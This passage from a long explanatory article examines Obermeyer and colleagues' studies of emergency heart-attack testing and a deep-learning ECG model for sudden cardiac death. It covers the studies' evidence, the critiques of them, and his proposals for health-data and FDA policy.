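The number of missing tests is therefore uncertain. If only the highest-risk fifth would benefit, and their testing rate rose from an average of 18.1% to 32.3%, the hospital would add tests equal to 15.6% of those it does now. A looser calculation gives 99.5%, but it assumes that a test is worth as much in untested patients as in tested ones, which selective labels put in doubt. In an August 2021 version of the paper, Mullainathan and Obermeyer had preferred an estimate of 61%. With the lowest estimate, 15.6%, dropping the poor-value tests and adding the missing ones would reduce testing by 47% overall and lower the cost to $59,390 per life-year.

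The researchers found a similar pattern in 4.4 million emergency visits by patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people. In this group, 52.6% of tests were poor value, and the number of missing tests was at least 17.9% of the number done. However, insurance claims don't include ECG or troponin results, and the researchers couldn't repeat their strongest check because they had no shift data.

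### Incentives and errors

Health economists usually explain excessive testing by money: hospitals and doctors earn more when they test more. Fear of lawsuits may push the same way, since missed heart attacks are still the top malpractice claim, as Obermeyer notes in his slides. In the study's model, if tests were always accurate, a doctor would order one when

believed risk of blockage > (cost of test − doctor's private gain) / (benefit of treatment − cost of treatment).

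A private gain from testing lowers the right-hand side, so the doctor tests some patients whose risk is too low to justify it, but it never makes the doctor skip a patient whose risk is high enough. The doctor skips such a patient only by underestimating the risk, which is an error on the left-hand side. Under-testing is therefore evidence of misjudgment, provided the doctors were not holding back for good medical reasons. Incentives may still explain part of the over-testing.

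On low-testing shifts, doctors tested the lowest-risk patients 87% less often than on high-testing shifts, but they also tested the highest-risk patients 82% less often. Doctors who ranked patients correctly would respond to pressure to test less by cutting the least useful tests first. Paying doctors to behave like their low-testing colleagues could therefore save money on low-risk patients but lead to deaths among high-risk patients.

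### How doctors misjudge risk

To study doctors' errors, Mullainathan and Obermeyer built a series of linear models with more and more variables, trained to predict test results. The model that best predicted the results used 224 variables, while the one that best predicted whom doctors chose to test used only 49. Doctors weighed most of those 49 fairly well. The extra information in the larger model predicted blockages but had no detectable relationship with doctors' choices, which suggests that doctors judge risk too simply.

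Chest pain was the exception. It does raise the risk of a blockage, but among patients with the same predicted risk, those with chest pain were 16 percentage points more likely to be tested. Doctors also gave too much weight to symptoms in general and too little to past laboratory results and vital signs, which are harder to take in at a glance. One explanation is that doctors judge by resemblance to a typical heart attack. In the version that the researchers adopt,

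judged risk = P(blockage | symptom) × *g*( P(symptom | blockage) / P(symptom | no blockage) ),

where *g* increases with the ratio in brackets. The first factor is the correct answer. The second inflates it for symptoms that are much more common in people with a blockage than in others, such as chest pain, and shrinks it for symptoms such as nausea and dizziness. As this predicts, patients with the most typical symptoms were 16.2 percentage points more likely to be tested than their risk warranted. The researchers call this evidence suggestive, because recorded symptoms may be tied to things that only the doctor observes.

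### Klein's objections

Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how experts make decisions in real settings, objects to this kind of comparison. Garfield, in *Lucidea's Lens*, reproduces his comments on a study of heart problems in the emergency department that has the same number of variables as this one, 16,405. Klein complains that the algorithm learned from outcomes while the doctors never had the chance. Emergency doctors often don't find out what became of a patient, and they don't get a report 30 days later. They also didn't see the thousands of variables, so he thinks it unfair to call their reliance on familiar symptoms a bias.

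This is a persuasive defence of the doctors' ability, but it doesn't show that the patients got the right tests. It helps to explain how a systematic error could survive for years. It also suggests that telling doctors what happened to their patients could reduce the error without an algorithm. More experienced doctors in the study did match their testing to risk slightly better, although that is only a correlation.

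Klein also suspects that the model contains "smuggled expertise", because many entries in a medical record reflect the judgment of the staff who made them. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) likewise warns that medical prediction models may learn only what a clinician was about to do next. The heart-attack model avoids the most serious form of this problem, because it is trained to predict the test result and its inputs stop at triage. But those inputs include earlier diagnoses and the nurse's choice of main symptom, so Klein is right that the model builds on clinicians' work.

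His last point is that the model's accuracy levels off at about 20 variables, few enough to teach. The paper's regressions give him some support. Adding the information from the 224-variable model to the 49-variable one raised the share of variation in test results explained from 21.8% to only 22.7%. Doctors may well use too simple a model, but they might not need a very complex one to get most of the improvement available from the linear models.

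### What such data can prove

In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, the economist Ashesh Rambachan (2021) proves that records of decisions can't show that anyone made a mistake without further assumptions. Any pattern of choices is consistent with perfect judgment if the missing outcomes could take any value, or if every recorded characteristic might affect what the decision-maker is trying to achieve. A doctor who tests one patient and not another of equal risk may know that the second has weak kidneys, which the dye used in the test could damage.

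To detect mistakes, the researcher has to assume that certain specified characteristics affect only the decision-maker's estimate of risk, and needs some way to limit what the missing outcomes could have been. Randomly assigning cases to stricter and more lenient decision-makers can provide those limits. Rambachan applied the method to New York judges deciding whom to release before trial, and estimated that at least 20% of them made systematic errors in predicting who would fail to appear in court.

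Rambachan did not reanalyse the heart-attack data, and he credits Mullainathan and Obermeyer with recognising the difficulty. Their comparison of shifts serves much the same purpose as the assignment of judges in his study. His other assumption is harder to defend in medicine, where age and past illness change both the risk of a blockage and the benefit of treating it. He tests judges one at a time, because pooling them requires assuming that they have the same aims and private information. The heart-attack study mostly pools its doctors, so it is better evidence that the hospital allocated tests badly than that any particular doctor did.

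### A trial in practice

A randomised trial could settle much of this by giving some doctors the algorithm's predictions and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. Baicker and Obermeyer wrote in February 2022 that one was under way. The US National Bureau of Economic Research describes a planned trial, HeartSpot, that would evaluate a previously developed model for the same testing decision, apparently the same algorithm. NIH's *Project 1* (2024) records a grant of $280,729 for the part of HeartSpot that concerns patients with dementia. No published results had been found by December 2026.

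A trial of a different AI tool gives some reason for caution. The tool helped emergency doctors identify and manage heart attacks, and the doctors followed evidence-based practice more often, but their patients' cardiovascular outcomes did not improve, according to Medical Xpress' *Using AI to support heart attack diagnosis in emergency department* (2024).

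## Sudden cardiac death: an algorithm trained on death certificates

Everyone who dies gets a death certificate, while heart-attack tests give results only for patients whom doctors choose to test. For his third study, Obermeyer trained a neural network to predict from an ECG whether a patient would die suddenly of a heart problem within a year, using death certificates as the outcome data. He published it with Schubert, Ross, Mullainathan and Lingman as *An ECG biomarker for sudden cardiac death discovered with deep learning* in *Nature* in June 2026.

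### Who gets a defibrillator

Sudden cardiac death is an unexpected death from a heart-related cause, generally within an hour of the first symptoms. It kills up to 300,000 Americans a year (Dockrill, 2026, *Scientists Discover a Hidden Heart Signal That Can Predict Sudden Cardiac Death*). The cause is often an arrhythmia, an abnormal rhythm that stops the heart from pumping properly. An implanted defibrillator can detect a dangerous rhythm and end it with a shock. But implanting one costs up to $50,000 and carries surgical risks, so doctors have to decide who needs it.

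Doctors' main guide to the risk of sudden cardiac death is left ventricular ejection fraction (LVEF), the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out per beat, which they measure with ultrasound. The study counts 35% or less as reduced. Obermeyer explained in Scientific American's *AI found a hidden heart-risk signal in 100-year-old ECG technology* that many people who die suddenly have a normal LVEF or never had the ultrasound. *Frontiers in the Risk Stratification and Prevention of Sudden Cardiac Arrest*, a 2026 review, describes 513 people in San Francisco whose autopsies pointed to a fatal arrhythmia. Only 32% had a previously diagnosed risk factor, such as a low LVEF, heart failure or an earlier heart attack.

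Relying on LVEF also leads doctors to implant defibrillators that never deliver a shock. Citing different studies, Obermeyer told a Senate committee in February 2024 that up to one-third of patients never need their defibrillators, and told a House committee in December 2025 that two-thirds of the devices never fire.

### Training and testing the network

The team linked more than 440,000 ECGs from one region of Sweden to death certificates and health records. The network was a standard 64-layer design. "There's nothing interesting about it," Obermeyer told Scientific American; he thought the data was the interesting part.

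According to the journal's *Peer Review File*, the risk score combined three kinds of prediction: sudden cardiac death, sudden cardiac death as opposed to death from other causes, and LVEF. As in the knee study, the outcome was the main training target but not the only one.

The reviewers saw results from a network that the team had trained on 30% of the data and tested on another 30%. The team promised to retrain the network on that 60%, make no further changes, and report how it performed on the remaining 40%, which it had not yet used. This guards against overfitting, in which a model learns quirks of the data its developers have been working with.

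The published results come from that last portion, which contained 119,541 ECGs from 35,885 patients under 80. The AUC was 0.872, according to Patient Care Online's *Artificial Intelligence ECG Model Identifies Patients at Higher Risk for Sudden Cardiac* (2026). The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random one who does not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score rose from 0.837 in the version that the reviewers saw, whereas overfitting would have made it fall.

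| Data | Outcome | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Sudden cardiac death on a death certificate | 0.872 |
| United States | Dangerous arrhythmia in the health record | 0.822 |
| Taiwan | Cardiac arrest caused by an arrhythmia | 0.767 |

### What a high-risk ECG means

In the Swedish test data, the network flagged 2.2% of the sample as high-risk, and 7.0% of this group died suddenly within a year. Reduced LVEF picked out 1.9% of the sample, with a rate of 4.6%. So out of 100 patients with a high-risk ECG, 7 would die suddenly within a year and 93 would not. Out of 100 with a reduced LVEF, about 5 would. (Strictly, the study counted ECGs, and patients had about three each.)

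If the risk stayed at 7% a year and nobody died of anything else, about 70 of the 100 would not have died suddenly after five years. Doctors who followed the algorithm would therefore also implant many defibrillators that went unused for years, so a high share of unused devices doesn't by itself prove that doctors choose patients badly.

Of the patients the network flagged, 86.1% had no known reduction in LVEF. That figure includes people whose LVEF nobody had measured, so it partly reflects how seldom doctors order the ultrasound. Patients whose LVEF was measured and normal provide a more informative comparison. Among them, those with high-risk ECGs had a sudden death rate of 6.4%, higher than the rate among patients with reduced LVEF.

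The version of the network that the reviewers saw missed most sudden cardiac deaths. Its high-risk group accounted for 20.4% of them, while people with reduced LVEF accounted for 18.1%. The published version flags slightly more people and may do better. But Obermeyer was generous to his own model when he told Congress that its predictions were "far more accurate than anything doctors use today". Its main advantage seems to be that it finds people whom LVEF doesn't flag.

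He also told Congress that the algorithm could spare patients defibrillators they don't need, but the evidence for this is weaker. In their replies to the reviewers, he and his colleagues wrote that patients with a reduced LVEF but no high-risk ECG "do quite well". Their own figures for that version imply that about 3.1% of these patients died suddenly within a year, roughly six times the average for the whole sample. That risk is too high for a doctor to withhold a defibrillator because of a reassuring ECG alone.

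### A feature that cardiologists had not described

To find out what the network was responding to, the team built a second network that generates artificial ECGs. It started from a low-risk patient's real ECG and changed the waveform step by step, guided by the first network's risk score, until the score was high. The researchers could then compare the original and altered traces by eye.

Cardiologists already knew many of the features that changed, such as axis deviation, a tilt in the overall direction of the heart's electrical signal. But one was new, a slurring of the downstroke after the main spike in aVL, one of the twelve views, or leads, that make up a standard ECG. Cardiologists weren't recording this feature, so nothing in their readings would have trained an algorithm to single it out. In the knee study, by contrast, nobody has identified what the network detects.

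Changxin Lai, a biomedical engineer who reviewed the paper for *Nature* and wrote a commentary on it, concluded that "even the most extensively studied data could contain unread messages", as Dockrill reports.

One reviewer was surprised that a single lead mattered so much, and asked whether the result would hold if the team repeated the experiment. The researchers replied that the change in aVL was consistently the most visible. They also trained twelve new networks, each on one lead. These had AUCs between 0.78 and 0.82, compared with 0.84 for the full network at that stage, and the aVL network did not stand out, at 0.79. The information is spread across the whole ECG, and people can see it most easily in aVL.

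The slur is also a weak predictor by itself. The team measured how steep the waveform was and how quickly that steepness changed. After the researchers adjusted for standard ECG measurements, the slur added about as much information as axis deviation. But when they used these measurements in lead aVL to pick the riskiest 1.8% of ECGs, only 1.4% to 1.6% of that group died suddenly, compared with 6.1% in a group of the same size picked by the full network. A cardiologist who learned to spot the slur would therefore be much worse than the network at identifying high-risk patients. The researchers present the slur as a source of hypotheses about the heart, not as a substitute for the model.

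Their leading hypothesis is fibrosis, a scarring of the heart muscle that can disrupt electrical signals. MRI scans of some high-risk patients showed subtle, diffuse scarring. Obermeyer told Scientific American that the link is preliminary and that nobody has confirmed it with biopsies.

### Errors in death certificates

The cause on a death certificate is somebody's conclusion, often reached without an autopsy, so the training target is partly a judgment target.

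These conclusions are often wrong. *Overreporting of Deaths From Coronary Heart Disease in New York City Hospitals* reviewed the hospital records behind 444 death certificates from 2003 and found that the certificates overstated coronary deaths by 51% among people aged 35 to 74, and by more among older people. *Accuracy of Death Certificates and Assessment of Factors for Misclassification* compared certificates with 450 autopsies at a Japanese geriatric hospital and found 55% agreement for heart disease. Neither study looked at Sweden or at sudden death in particular, but sudden cardiac death is probably harder to certify than heart disease in general, because its definition depends on what happened just before the death. *Incidence of sudden cardiac death in the young*, a systematic review, notes that researchers who rely on certificates usually can't apply the standard definition.

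A defibrillator may not have been able to prevent every death that meets the definition. *Countywide burden, pathology, and genetics of lethal hypertrophic cardiomyopathy* describes how investigators in San Francisco combined autopsies with medical records. They counted a death as arrhythmic only if they found no other explanation, such as a haemorrhage, an overdose or heart failure with fluid in the lungs. They classified 58% of 877 presumed sudden cardiac deaths as arrhythmic. If the same share applied to the Swedish patients, a defibrillator could have prevented about 4 of the 7 deaths per 100.

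Systematic errors are the most worrying. A doctor who knows that the dead person had heart disease may be more likely to record a cardiac cause on the death certificate, and a network trained on those certificates would learn to recognise people with known heart disease.

The Taiwanese data help because they include detailed investigations of each case. The network could still identify patients who later had an arrhythmic arrest, but in the version under review it could barely distinguish patients who had other kinds of cardiac arrest from controls (AUC 0.585). This is fairly good evidence that it learned something about arrhythmias despite the flawed labels. One reviewer objected that the Taiwanese patients came from an emergency room and did not resemble the Swedish ones, and suggested moving such comparisons to a supplement or dropping them. The researchers kept them in the main text,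 arguing that no single definition of sudden cardiac death is perfect and that a model should be able to predict several. Their argument seems right, although the Taiwanese sample is small.

Another approach is to use fewer cases and check them more carefully. In *An ECG-based artificial intelligence model for assessment of sudden cardiac death risk*, Holmstrom, Chugh and colleagues (2024) trained a network on ECGs from 1,796 people in and around Portland, Oregon, whose deaths the researchers had identified as they occurred.

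### Arrhythmias that nobody records

The outcome in the American check was ventricular fibrillation or ventricular tachycardia, the fast rhythms that defibrillators treat. Health records showed one of these rhythms within a year of 29.1% of the riskiest 2.2% of ECGs, compared with 3.8% of all ECGs.

Such a rhythm enters the record only if someone is monitoring the heart before the rhythm stops by itself or kills the patient. American hospitals also earn more when a patient's record includes one of these arrhythmias, so they have a reason to look for them. One reviewer asked why a network trained in Sweden predicted arrhythmias better in the United States. The researchers answered that Swedish patients are healthier and more alike, which makes them harder to rank, and that Swedish hospitals probably miss more arrhythmias.

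Both explanations are plausible, but the second raises the selective-labels problem again. If American doctors mainly monitor patients who already look ill, recorded arrhythmias will rise with predicted risk faster than real ones do, and the 29.1% may exaggerate how well the network separates patients.

Another reviewer noticed that among the highest-risk Swedish patients, sudden deaths rose more steeply than recorded arrhythmias, and wondered whether the network was finding deaths that no defibrillator could prevent. The researchers suggested that these patients may die before anyone records an arrhythmia. In a simulation, about 10% less testing in the riskiest tenth of patients was enough to produce the pattern. Their explanation is therefore possible but unproven, and the team agreed to mention both explanations in the paper.

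The reviewers also prompted the team to apply the Swedish cut-off, a predicted risk of 4%, to the American patients. It flagged 22.6% of their ECGs, compared with 1.8% in Sweden at that stage. An American health system would have to follow up more than a fifth of its ECGs or choose a stricter cut-off.

### When treatment changes the outcome

If a defibrillator saves someone, the data show no sudden death. A network trained on such patients would learn that their ECGs indicate low risk, so the team left out ECGs recorded after a patient received a defibrillator.

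Excluding patients with defibrillators makes the comparison with LVEF harder to interpret. Doctors had already used LVEF to give defibrillators to some of the riskiest patients, and in the version under review, at least, the team measured accuracy only among the remaining patients. The 4.6% death rate may therefore understate how dangerous a low LVEF is without treatment. It could also overstate the danger if doctors withheld defibrillators from patients they considered too ill to benefit.

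The team did use the patients with defibrillators to estimate whether the devices help people with high-risk ECGs. In simplified form, the regression was

death = *a* + *b* × (high-risk ECG) + *c* × (defibrillator) + *d* × (high-risk ECG × defibrillator).

The coefficient *d* is the estimated benefit. In an invented example, 1% of patients with ordinary ECGs and no defibrillator die suddenly, compared with 3% of those with one, because doctors give the device to people who are in more danger. Among high-risk patients without a defibrillator, 7% die. Adding the same 2 points gives an expected rate of 9% for high-risk patients with one. If only 4% of them die, *d* is −5 points, a 56% reduction from the expected rate.

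By the published estimate, flagged patients with defibrillators had 54.4% fewer sudden cardiac deaths than expected. This estimate assumes that doctors selected patients the same way in both groups. In the invented example, if selection added nothing to the high-risk patients' risk, the expected rate would be 7% and the reduction only 43%.

One reviewer lost confidence in the method because defibrillators seemed to *increase* sudden death (a positive *c*) while reducing deaths overall. The researchers replied, as explained above, that doctors choose patients for their risk of sudden death, not their risk of dying in general. They added that the same method, applied to patients with a reduced LVEF, gives results close to those of randomised trials. This is reassuring, but doctors choose those patients by a known rule. They usually have some other reason to implant a defibrillator in someone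 with a normal LVEF, perhaps an earlier arrhythmia, so the selection may work differently. The researchers agree that only randomised trials can show whether the people their network flags would benefit.

### Testing in Montana

Sumeet Chugh, who directs a cardiac arrest centre at Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles, told Scientific American that "there is much more research to be done" before such findings can guide which patients get defibrillators. In Cedars-Sinai's *How AI Is Helping Predict and Prevent Cardiac Arrest and Heart Attack*, he describes LVEF, the current method, as increasingly inadequate. He also co-wrote the Portland study, so he has a competing model.

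Obermeyer told the magazine that he wouldn't suggest a patient get a defibrillator based on a high-risk ECG alone. He proposed using the result to decide who needs further tests.

His team is trying roughly this in Montana. At the House hearing, Obermeyer said the team had begun testing the system with Providence St. Patrick Hospital in Missoula and rural hospitals nearby. Clinicians tell patients that their ECG looks high-risk and offer them a patch that monitors the heart continuously, according to HCPLive's *New AI Tool May Effectively Predict Sudden Cardiac Arrest Risk in Otherwise* (2026). The patches should catch arrhythmias that ordinary records miss. But to show that flagged patients have more arrhythmias, the team would also need to monitor some patients whose ECGs look normal. It appears to have published no results from Montana as of early December 2026.

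Other researchers can measure the slur on their own ECGs, but they can't easily run the network on their own patients because the team has not released its weights, the numbers it learned in training. One reviewer was "disappointed" by this. Obermeyer replied that the team would prefer to release the weights but was unsure how European privacy law applies, and would reconsider after publication.

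### What Obermeyer asks of the government

Obermeyer has used the ECG work in both of his testimonies to argue for policy changes. His first request is for easier access to health data, because an algorithm can't learn from outcomes unless somebody links them to the ECGs or images. He told the House committee that assembling the data took ten years, and that he ended up working in Sweden because it was still faster than the United States. He wants the health department to approve standard methods for removing patients' identities from images and notes, and to stop vendors of electronic records from restricting access or charging excessive fees. He also wants federal agencies to publish how long they take to deliver data and to aim for days instead of months.

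The second request concerns the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates many medical algorithms as devices. Obermeyer finds the boundaries of this category arbitrary, because an algorithm that uses ECG waveforms counts as a device while one that uses laboratory results for the same purpose is exempt. He puts the cost of approval at nearly $1 million. He wants the FDA to focus on how accurately an algorithm predicts a stated outcome in data that are new to it and representative of the whole population. In 2024 he also said that developers must be honest about the target, so that nobody could sell a prediction of health-care cost as a prediction of health need. Regulators would then not have to understand how the algorithm works inside.

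This test would have exposed the cost algorithm in the 2019 study. It would be less effective when the target is correctly named but contains errors. A network could accurately predict which certificates list "sudden cardiac death" and still be partly predicting how doctors fill them in. Regulators would need to examine how the outcome data were produced, as the reviewers of the ECG study did.

Third, he wants Medicare to pay for algorithms according to the value they create, through billing codes that aren't tied to one company's product. He argues that companies underinvest in medical AI because they don't know what insurers will pay. At the hearing he described codes for tools "shown to improve outcomes", but in his written testimony he used a different standard, a certain level of predictive accuracy, as an example of the evidence Medicare might require. He concedes in a footnote to that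 testimony that finding out how an AI tool affects patients' health takes a randomised trial. In 2024 he had compared his proposal to drug regulation, but the FDA judges drugs by their effects on patients in such trials, and he was asking it to judge algorithms by their predictions.

Obermeyer disclosed his role in Dandelion Health on both occasions. The company has an interest in evaluating algorithms as well as in selling data. In 2024 it was offering developers a free service, funded by two foundations, that tested their algorithms on its records. By the end of 2025 it was working with the American Heart Association to evaluate AI for heart disease. Obermeyer suggested that the FDA could do such evaluations itself or work with professional societies, and the second option could bring Dandelion business. Easier access to data might also help its competitors.
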